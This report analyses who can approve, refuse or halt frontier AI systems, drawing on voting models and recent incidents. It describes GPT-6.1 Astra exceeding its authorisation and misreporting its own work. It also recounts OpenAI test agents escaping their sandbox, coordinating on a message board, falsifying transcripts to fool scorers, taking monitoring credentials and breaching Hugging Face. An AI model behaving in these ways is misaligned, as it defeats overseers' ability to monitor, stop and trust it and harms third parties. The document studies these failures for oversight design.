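Staged release is most useful to a company whose approvers share their evidence, as OpenAI's appear to. If the approvers all relied on the same report, staged release saves about five times what it costs, because real use can reveal a danger that the report missed. It costs more than it saves when the approvers' errors are independent, because few dangerous models then pass.

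This depends on the first stage being informative. Trusted defenders can discover that a model is unreliable or exceeds its instructions, but their experience is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. A few days may also be too short for rare failures to appear. OpenAI announced the wider release for "the coming days" before the first organizations had produced any results, and it did not describe a separate approval for each stage. If access expands automatically unless someone objects, one approval at the start can be enough for the whole release.

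Releasing a model to only a few users also cannot contain some dangers. A company that lets users download a model cannot get the copies back. OpenAI can restrict access to Astra again because users reach it through the company's own services, but it cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

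Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations but does not identify them.

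Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had also improved, becoming less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model may also be more likely to continue when it should stop to ask for permission, so OpenAI had to weigh the improvement against that risk.

Jain explained the decision, but the reports don't identify who made it. The chief executive may have accepted the Safety Advisory Group's advice to refuse, or may have decided alone. We would draw different conclusions about the advisers' influence in each case.

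Refusing an update deprives users of less than refusing a wholly new model, because they can keep the old version and miss only the improvement. If the update is worth a tenth as much as a new model but could do the same additional harm, the loss ratio is ten times as high, and a stricter rule makes sense. That supports OpenAI's decision, even if GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have caused no serious harm.

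But if each model only has to be as safe as the previous version, a mistake in one release lowers the safety standard for the next. The reports do not say whether OpenAI also applied a fixed standard.

### What outside reviewers can do

Outside tests can provide evidence that is missing from a company's own reports. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better at staying within its authorized scope.

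The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because they came from different tests. But someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have viewed the AI model more favourably. In the voting model, this counts as a mixed review, and OpenAI alone decides how to treat it. The institute can publish its findings but cannot block a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the same is true at most laboratories, where an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees. This access doesn't give the evaluators a vote, but it could make their errors less dependent on what the company chooses to report.

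In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't give outsiders a veto. A company could let its new board committee block a release, which would add another evaluator in series, but the committee would still be part of the company.

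Illinois has put audits of AI developers into law. An audit law creates a veto if a developer may not release a model until an auditor approves it. The auditor is then an evaluator in series. If the auditor instead checks afterwards whether the company followed its own procedures, the audit can discourage bypasses like the one in India but cannot stop a particular release. Such an auditor may also approve a company that carefully followed a weak standard.

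The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power mainly concerns models already on the market, and providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

The organizations that use AI models can also check them. Wang argues that a hospital or bank should have the final say over what an AI system does in its own work, because it understands the context and bears the consequences, while developers should still control access to the most dangerous capabilities. A customer uses a model only if both the developer and the customer approve it, so the two are in series. But when a model's danger affects everyone, one customer's approval is enough to expose them all, so the customers are in parallel. If 20 customers each independently accept 20% of dangerous models, the chance that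 at least one accepts a given dangerous model is about 99%. Customers' caution therefore protects them from unsuitable uses but cannot replace the developer's review.

### The cost of refusing a safe model

The case against strict review is especially strong in cybersecurity, because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds unknown flaws can help the makers of a browser or operating system fix them before anyone exploits them. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI had already found two unknown flaws during its tests and was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

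The case for strict review is that some losses are permanent. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger is that its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company that wrongly rejects a safe model today can release it next month, but it can't reverse a successful attack on a power grid.

Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as 10,000 weeks of the model's use would do good. A four-week delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.04 percentage points. But if leaving flaws unrepaired during those weeks raises the chance of an equally bad attack by 0.04 points, the delay has to lower the risk from the model by more than 0.08 points. Refusing a release can also do permanent harm if it allows an attack that the model would have helped to prevent.

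The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much defenders would gain in those weeks, and whether they could gain it without a general release. Giving access to selected defenders provides some of the benefit at lower risk, so it is hard to justify either a complete refusal or an immediate release of every function. But it leaves out smaller organizations that OpenAI hasn't chosen, which may be the least able to protect themselves. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the choice, since it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

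### Why nobody knows these bodies' error rates

These bodies have no record of catastrophic models from which to estimate p2. Even if one had reviewed ten dangerous models and refused them all, its true p2 could still be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence limit. Estimating p1 requires knowing which refused models were safe, and nobody can yet say whether GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them.

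The individual verdicts are also missing from the public record. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the reasoning behind major deployment decisions and to keep internal records of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. Outsiders who see only the final decision cannot work out how often the group and the chief executive disagree, or whether they make the same mistakes.

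Many of the verdicts are more complicated than yes or no. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. If a company adds safeguards after a first refusal and then releases the model, both decisions may be correct, because the second proposal was for a safer system. Counting the two decisions as one case would give misleading error rates.

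OpenAI may have some of the numbers for the loss ratio β, since its Frontier Governance Framework says that the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. The framework does not include these estimates, which depend on foreseeing how people will misuse a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the methods for foreseeing misuse as immature.

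People would also have to agree on which harms and gains to count. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework, which follows legal requirements, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These thresholds determine which risks each document covers and don't estimate the harm a release would do. But β could be much lower if it counted only harms that meet the first definition than if it also counted the smaller incidents, and it would be lower still if a company counted its own revenue as a gain.

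## Who can halt an AI system that is already running

Someone who reviews a release starts with a proposal and test results, but someone who might halt a running system first has to notice a problem and realize that it is serious enough to act on. An incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026 shows how long this can take. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI began stopping the tests six days after the attack had ended.

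The main source on the halting decisions is OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a separate account of what the agents did. The three researchers come from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems. They worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment from it. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they can't confirm what its staff knew in May or why nobody ordered a halt in June.

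### Three warnings

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a file it needed. OpenAI had set up the server only to supply agents with software, but other agents found notes like this one and left their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May some agents were also using it to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time, but training and testing continued.

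On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. When responders investigated the next day, they found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

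A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly also examined the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel reported that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By OpenAI's dates, some of its staff knew about the message board on 27 June, eight days before its leaders had to deal with a compromised server without knowing about the board. The on-call staff may have passed on only their conclusion that the run could continue. If so, the leaders were in the same position as the NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch without hearing the engineers' objection.

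### The restart on 7 July

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and started a new message board that afternoon. They obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board during the period they studied and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted until 13 July.

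OpenAI did not order a halt during the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and because the agents had not found what they were searching for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Both explanations may be partly right.

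OpenAI missed a halt when it let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Restarting the evaluations on 7 July was a different error, closer to a wrongful release, because someone approved an action that should not have gone ahead. Requiring a second signature for the restart might have prevented it, provided that the second person knew about the message board, but requiring a second signature for a halt could only have made a halt less likely on 27 June.

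OpenAI had treated the server as the problem and repaired it. A review of the restart should also have considered whether the agents would look for another way out, which the repair didn't settle. The report doesn't identify who approved the restart or what evidence they saw.

### Ten days from alert to full shutdown

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with the server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had taken full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. People deciding whether to halt a system depend on such tools, so an agent that could tamper with one might mislead all of those people at once.

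The next day OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It then stopped much more than the evaluation.

| Date | What prompted action | What OpenAI stopped | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about network activity | Nothing | None needed |
| 5 July | Server failure | The server | Rebuilt server with known flaws blocked; evaluations resumed after two days |
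| 19–20 July | Alert about account activity | ExploitGym runs, then all new launches | No automatic restart, even for lower-risk cyber evaluations |
| 23–29 July | Link to the Hugging Face attack | All work with the main research model and its family, including training | Case by case, with network limits, monitoring and review |

Incident responders carried out the early stops. OpenAI does not name the person who ordered the wider shutdown, although the teams involved reported regularly to its executives.

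An order to stop may also leave some versions of a model running. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version with little traffic, which they stopped on 29 July. A company that had rehearsed a complete shutdown would more likely have had a full list of what was running.

OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August because of doubt about the model's hacking ability, so nobody had to recognize an attack in progress. The stricter security requirements also set out what staff had to do to resume the work.

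### Missing signatures or missing alarms

If a halt had required too many people to agree, we would expect to find someone who asked for one and was blocked. OpenAI describes no such dispute. On 27 June the people who investigated the alert did not want to stop the run, and on 19 July responders began stopping runs the same day. Requiring fewer votes for a halt would not have helped on 27 June, because even when one person can halt a system, someone has to think it should stop.

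The main problem therefore seems to have been that evaluators did not recognize the danger. If the internal team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July had each had an independent 20% chance of missing it, all three would have missed it only 0.8% of the time. We know about the case because all three missed it, so we can't use it to estimate how often staff miss real dangers. But a shared assumption is a more likely explanation than three separate lapses. Because the test measured hacking ability, staff may have expected the agents to behave like hackers and so discounted signs that the agents had left the test. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation.

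Anthropic, like OpenAI, recognized incidents late. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own past evaluations, which could reveal incidents but was too late to halt them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed hacking by its models during testing.

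Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's finding that the incident exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Only monitoring and response concern the decision to halt. With better isolation, OpenAI might not have needed to make that decision.

Structure may still have contributed. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their restoration, which suggests that staff were not always sure who could do these things. Someone who wrongly believes they need permission will wait for it, so unclear authority can cause the same delay as requiring another approval. The people who saw the warnings also did not all share what they knew, a problem that a shared record might fix but a different voting rule would not.

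The on-call staff may also have required too much evidence. Pausing an internal evaluation takes nothing away from customers, so it usually does much less harm than halting a model that hospitals or businesses rely on. If a pause loses one unit of value and prevents a loss of 1,000 when the danger is real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.1%. Staff could therefore have had good reason to stop the agents even if they thought the agents were probably harmless.

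### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

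Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause. The 27 June alert was genuine, and the staff who investigated it found the message board, so they could hardly have called it a conclusive false alarm. They could still have decided that such behaviour was harmless in a hacking test. The rule works only if staff first ask whether the agents did what the monitor reported, and wait until after the pause to judge how much it matters.

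On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But that alert came from a different kind of monitoring tool, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. Until then, they could not have known which evaluation to pause.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's own, and the company now knows what to look for. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen.

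False alarms could also overwhelm the people who respond to them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If it ran 20,000 harmless agents over five days and a monitor sent a severe alert about 1% of them, staff would receive one false alarm every 36 minutes, day and night. They would have little time to investigate each one and would probably start quickly dismissing them. At a rate of 0.1%, they would receive four a day, which a small team could handle.

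Pausing only the agent that caused the alert limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it would have done little against 700 agents attacking together. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop every run of a given evaluation or type of agent. Staff could stop one agent on weak evidence, and stop the whole evaluation if several agents seem to be working together.

The company is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond, which counts their silence as a vote to halt. That makes sense for an internal test at night, when an absent employee cannot judge the danger and stopping harms no customers. Automatically halting a model in public use would be more disruptive.

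Monitors and investigators also need records they can trust. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications were small in scale and apparently meant to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they concern the same records. Several people reviewing one falsified log would make the same mistake, so the people who can halt a system should have at least one record that the agents cannot access.

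### What outsiders could do

Hugging Face could defend its own systems without anyone's permission, but it could not switch off OpenAI's agents. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking about its own data. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed its role about ten days after the intrusion. During the attack, even an outsider with the legal power to order a halt would not have known whom to send the order to.

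The official responses in the United States came later and were mostly requests for information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a House of Representatives subcommittee requested a briefing and a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records. Neither ordered the company to stop anything. The preserved records could help a later investigation establish who knew about the message board and when.

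The European Commission's power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled is more direct. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, officials can first request information, evaluate the model and hold a dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments of its own, but they need not take every step. If they took all three and each lasted a week, the order would arrive after three weeks. The attack on Hugging Face was over in about three days. The procedure is better suited to a model that remains dangerous for months.

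The Commission's power might not have applied to this incident anyway. It mainly covers models on the market, and the model that did most of the work in the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover this model either. The Commission could therefore lack the authority to stop a test in which a prototype escapes, even if the prototype is more dangerous than the finished products it can recall.

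Other governments have only begun to discuss such powers. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The declaration indicates that they want an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain capabilities. Once convened, the governments would still have to make several decisions before a system was halted.

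### Names, dates and tested stops

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) argues that people lose control of AI systems by delegating it until nobody is in a position to refuse. It defines control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and intervene in time to change the outcome. People with this ability must also be accountable for not using it. In these terms, OpenAI detected something in June, but there is no sign that anyone challenged the advice to continue.

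"Polyarchy and Hierarchy in Fallible Organizations" calls for every company that builds or uses advanced AI to say publicly who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI development outpaces checking. Each answer must do more than describe a process. It must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested its stop should say so.

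Some of what Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would have been useful at OpenAI. Their proposed record lists who supplied the evidence for a decision, who challenged it, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. If the on-call staff had written such a record on 27 June, the people who approved the restart on 7 July could have read about the message board. They also propose that supervisors record and review their decisions not to act, which matters because OpenAI's most consequential decision in June was to let a run continue.

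The second proposal is to place a supervisor inside each laboratory who can order a stop. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and a fund financed by all participating laboratories would employ the supervisor's team. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

That sequence could be too slow. The agents obtained data from Hugging Face about 76 hours after they regained internet access. If each of the three steps took a day, a concern raised as soon as they regained access would have reached a final decision only about four hours before they obtained the data. The supervisor would need to pause the system first and let the others review the pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues provide for a short emergency stop and a fast appeal, but leave the rules for both to a later contract.

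The list of actions that the supervisor could stop also has a gap. It covers starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models and allowing agents to operate outside their test environment, but at OpenAI the agents left their test environment without anyone allowing it. The contract would also have to let the supervisor stop an evaluation that someone had properly approved but that later went wrong.

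Their third proposal is that companies publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two would show whether a company is starting its next system before dealing with what it learned about the previous one, though they say neither number measures safety. In the OpenAI case, they count about two months between the first visible signs and an adequate understanding of them.

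Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their arrangements for now. Contracts would come later, and then laws, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract. They support their case with fifty older mechanisms, from referees to product recalls, and find that almost all began as a single rule. They chose the examples to illustrate their argument, so the list can't show how often new veto powers succeed, and they do not claim to have shown that their measures would work. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

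### One holder of the power, or several

Giving one named person the power to halt a system makes it clear who has to act, but that person's mistake or fear may then be enough to keep a dangerous system running. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much to lose personally will choose whatever is easiest to defend. If a company punishes missed dangers but not needless stops, the person will halt systems too often, and if it punishes delays, too rarely. The proposed remedy is to judge the person on whether they considered the evidence properly, whatever happened afterwards.

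In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper mainly about military uses of AI, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a veto should have triggers set in advance, an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation. In their simple model, responsibility becomes less enforceable as more people share it. With six people, about 13% of it remains enforceable, compared with 100% with a binding veto. But the model assumes the 100%, so it does not test whether the person with the veto would use it. Switzerland's financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

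A second person with the power to halt a system helps most if the same executives can't pressure both people. Suppose each person recognizes 80% of dangerous systems, and executives talk their own staff out of half of all halts.

| Who can order a halt alone | Dangerous systems halted |
|---|---|
| One employee | 40% |
| Either of two employees under the same pressure | 48% |
| One employee or one independent outsider | 88% |

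The second employee adds little because the pressure silences both employees at the same time. The outsider adds much more, but also increases needless halts. If each person would wrongly halt 20% of safe systems, and executives again prevent half of their employee's halts, adding the outsider raises the share of safe systems halted from 10% to 28%. That may be acceptable for an internal test, which can resume the next morning. For a model in a hospital, the outsider could be allowed to order only a short pause, and a longer halt could require someone else's agreement.

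The outsider must also understand the company's systems, and many people with that knowledge have worked for an AI developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, declarations of interest and a waiting period before a supervisor can join the company. They accept that these rules reduce the dependence but don't remove it.

A person with the authority to halt a system must also be technically able to do so. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats control as lost when people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concludes that stopping the OpenAI incident does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents, which may be better at hiding what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

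Some systems may act so fast that a halt would come too late to help. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that starting such a system means giving up control of it, so two people should have to approve the start.

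## Several developers, and one project with several vetoes

Several companies are building advanced AI, and each decides for itself what to release. A supervisor who can stop one company's model has no power over a similar model at another. Even if all the companies have strict rules, the danger to the public depends on how their decisions combine.

### Ten strict developers

Sah and Stiglitz describe an organization made up of several units, any of which can approve a project, where each unit is itself a hierarchy. They say that this polyarchy of hierarchies corresponds "rather loosely" to a market economy. If there are m units with n levels each, and every evaluator approves a project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability

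$$1-(1-p^n)^m$$

If the units use some other rule, their own acceptance rate takes the place of pⁿ. A developer that requires four approvals out of five releases 0.67% of dangerous designs at the usual error rates. If ten such developers consider the same dangerous design and err independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

$$1-(1-0.0067)^{10}=6.5\%$$

The next table uses the main example and counts the gain or harm from a design once, however many developers release it.

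| Developers and rule | Safe designs released | Dangerous designs released | Value per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| Ten, 4 of 5 each | over 99.9% | 6.5% | 0.62 |
| Ten, 5 of 5 each | 98.1% | 0.32% | 0.92 |

With the four-of-five rule, ten developers do better than one if the loss ratio is below about 4.5, and slightly worse at the main example's 5.3. If each of the ten instead requires all five of its evaluators to approve, they make fewer errors of both kinds than the single developer. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a suitable polyarchy of hierarchies can always reduce both kinds of error compared with one evaluator. Here that takes up to 50 evaluators instead of five. The number of developers also has to stay limited, because under any fixed rule the chance that at least one of them releases a given design approaches certainty as more join.

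Shared errors weaken review inside a company, which is why a company wants its reviewers to have independent evidence. Across several developers, shared errors instead reduce the chance that at least one releases a dangerous design. Suppose there are ten developers, each developer's evaluation report misses the danger in 10% of dangerous designs, as in the earlier example, and four of five readers must approve. If the reports miss dangers independently, 54% of dangerous designs are released by at least one developer. If the reports all miss the same dangers, the figure is 11%. When errors are independent, each additional developer adds another chance that a danger will be overlooked and the design released.

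Sah and Stiglitz mention that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organization's decision affects the value of other organizations' projects. They were thinking of ordinary businesses, but a catastrophic release would affect everyone, including the developers that had refused the same design.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study the same problem in a setting without companies or committees. In one of their examples, any of 20 countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of several well-meaning parties acts on its own judgment, someone will act too often.

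In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N parties observes V plus an independent random error. Each one acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one party acts is

$$1-F(-V)^N$$

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the initiative is harmful. One party alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party goes ahead is about 50% with four parties and 82% with ten.

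Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further above the truth. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

Bostrom and colleagues also give historical cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, as many other people could have done. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

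"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a principle under which each of several parties able to act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can first try sharing data and reasoning. This may fail because the parties don't know who the others are, because sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, or because they still disagree afterwards.

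The second is for each party to correct for the curse in its own reasoning, as a careful bidder lowers a bid. Each party should decide as if everyone else has judged the initiative harmful, like the juror who decides as if everyone else will vote to convict. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a party deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. The best cut-off rises to 0.54 with two parties and to 1 with four.

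By the same reasoning, the ten developers should tighten their rule. Suppose nine of them require unanimity and have all refused a design. Unanimous committees often refuse safe designs, but nine refusals cut the odds that this one is safe by a factor of about 36. If the tenth developer's committee votes four to one in favour, the likelihood ratio falls from 64 to 1.8, which is too low for a loss ratio of 5.3. A unanimous vote leaves a ratio of 29, which is high enough. So each developer should require five approvals when the other nine do, although four would be best if it were alone.

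Developers can apply this remedy without an agreement between them, but they must care about the common good and know roughly how many others are deciding. A developer that mainly wants to be first would draw the opposite conclusion, since a refusal gives the market to a rival.

Bostrom and colleagues' third remedy is moral deference, in which people keep their own opinions but defer to others when they act. A joint vote would make this deference compulsory.

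### When the lone actor is right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a lone actor is sometimes right, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. In Sah's example from economics, two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which later became a landmark, before one of them accepted it. If economics had had only one journal with one chance to publish, the paper might never have been published.

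Such cases are a good argument for letting people publish unusual ideas, because a bad economics paper does little harm and a good one can be very valuable. The loss ratio is low, so a polyarchy is the right structure. The argument is much weaker for an AI model that could cause a catastrophe. History is also a poor guide to these rare losses, since most lone actors in the past could not have done that much damage.

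However, the people who want to stop may be the correct minority. Bostrom and colleagues also apply their principle to "spoilers", who can block something alone, because blocking alone is equivalent to acting alone with the signs reversed. An engineer who alone wants to halt a model would have to ask whether everyone else's lack of concern is evidence of safety. It is weak evidence if they all read the same report. A general duty to conform would suppress useful warnings along with mistaken ones.

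### One release decision instead of ten

Governments could remove the curse by putting development into a single project with one release decision. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a tentative case for such a project. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. A project with at least a temporary monopoly could slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. Protecting its models from theft would also be easier, and sharing control among several countries would make it harder for one of them to become a dictatorship.

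In the example with flawed reports, one project using the four-of-five rule would release 7.5% of dangerous designs, compared with 54% for ten developers whose reports miss different dangers. But if one developer outside the project releases models on a single signature, at least 20% of dangerous designs get out, however strict the project is. Forethought therefore wants member countries to ban very large training runs outside the project unless the project approves them.

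Forethought also says that a multinational project may be bureaucratic and badly run, and could fall behind competitors or lose control of its own AI. It adds that such a project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would, and might innovate less.

Sah explains why concentrating authority is risky even if the people in charge are no worse on average. He compares a society to a fortune managed by investors of uncertain ability. If average ability is the same, one manager gives the same expected return as many managers, but the results vary much more. He adds that centralized countries in the decades after the Second World War included a few striking successes, such as Singapore, and many failures.

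Suppose ten dangerous designs each go to only one review body. A body is equally likely to be competent, releasing 1% of the dangerous designs it reviews, or incompetent, releasing 20%. Nobody can tell in advance which it is.

| Outcome | One body reviews all ten | Ten bodies review one each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number released | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Chance that none is released | 51% | 33% |
| Chance that three or more are released | 16% | 8% |

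Sah argues that volatility does lasting damage when a society cannot recover from falling below some threshold. This is a reason to avoid a single body if the world could survive one or two dangerous releases but not three. If the first release would be catastrophic, the single body is better, because it is more likely to release no dangerous models. Sah's argument is therefore stronger against concentrated political power, where mistakes accumulate, than against a single decision about a catastrophic model.

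Choosing the people in charge carefully helps less than one might hope. Sah notes that candidates learn to pass whatever test decides the appointment, and that the abilities a society needs change faster than its tests do. Who makes the appointments also matters. Sah and Stiglitz compare two managers who each choose their own successor with a pair whose senior member chooses both. When one manager chooses both, the successors are more often both competent, but also more often both incompetent. A joint project could reduce the risk that all its evaluators are incompetent by having each partner appoint its own.

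### When partners want different things

So far this report has assumed that all the evaluators want the same result, but countries in a joint project would have conflicting interests. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, work out what preferences an organization appears to have when its members' preferences differ.

They convert each member's utility u, a number for how much that member likes an outcome, into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). They then combine the probabilities under the organization's rule and find the utility at which a single person would approve equally often. Under unanimity, that utility is close to the lowest member's utility or the sum of all the members' utilities, whichever is lower, while under polyarchy it is close to the highest member's utility.

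In their example, an outcome x has a utility of 5 + x for one member, A, and −5 + 3x for the other, B. The organization can take a bet with an even chance of x = +10 or x = −10. Under unanimity, a win has a utility of 15 and a loss −40, an average of −12.5. Under polyarchy, a win has a utility of 40 and a loss −5, an average of 17.5. The table also shows the members on their own.

| Who decides | Sure payment that is equally good | Chance of winning needed to accept |
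|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 25% |
| B alone | 0 | 58% |
| Both must approve | −2.5 | 73% |
| Either can approve | 4.4 | 11% |

Neither member is averse to risk, since each is indifferent between the bet and a guaranteed payoff of zero. The caution and the boldness come entirely from the decision rule, and Csaszar and Eklund find that both grow as more members join.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The calculation assumes that the organization's derived utility describes its attitude to gambles. If A and B instead voted on the bet itself, knowing the odds, unanimity would require a winning chance of about 58%, B's minimum, and polyarchy would require 25%, A's minimum.

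The members can also want opposite things. Csaszar and Eklund imagine a university department where one group prefers theorists and the other prefers empirical researchers. If both groups must agree, only candidates in the middle have much chance, and even the most acceptable one is approved only about 20% of the time. Partners in an AI project could be similarly divided over how much of a model's computing time to reserve for military work, and might reject every plan even if they agreed completely about the risks.

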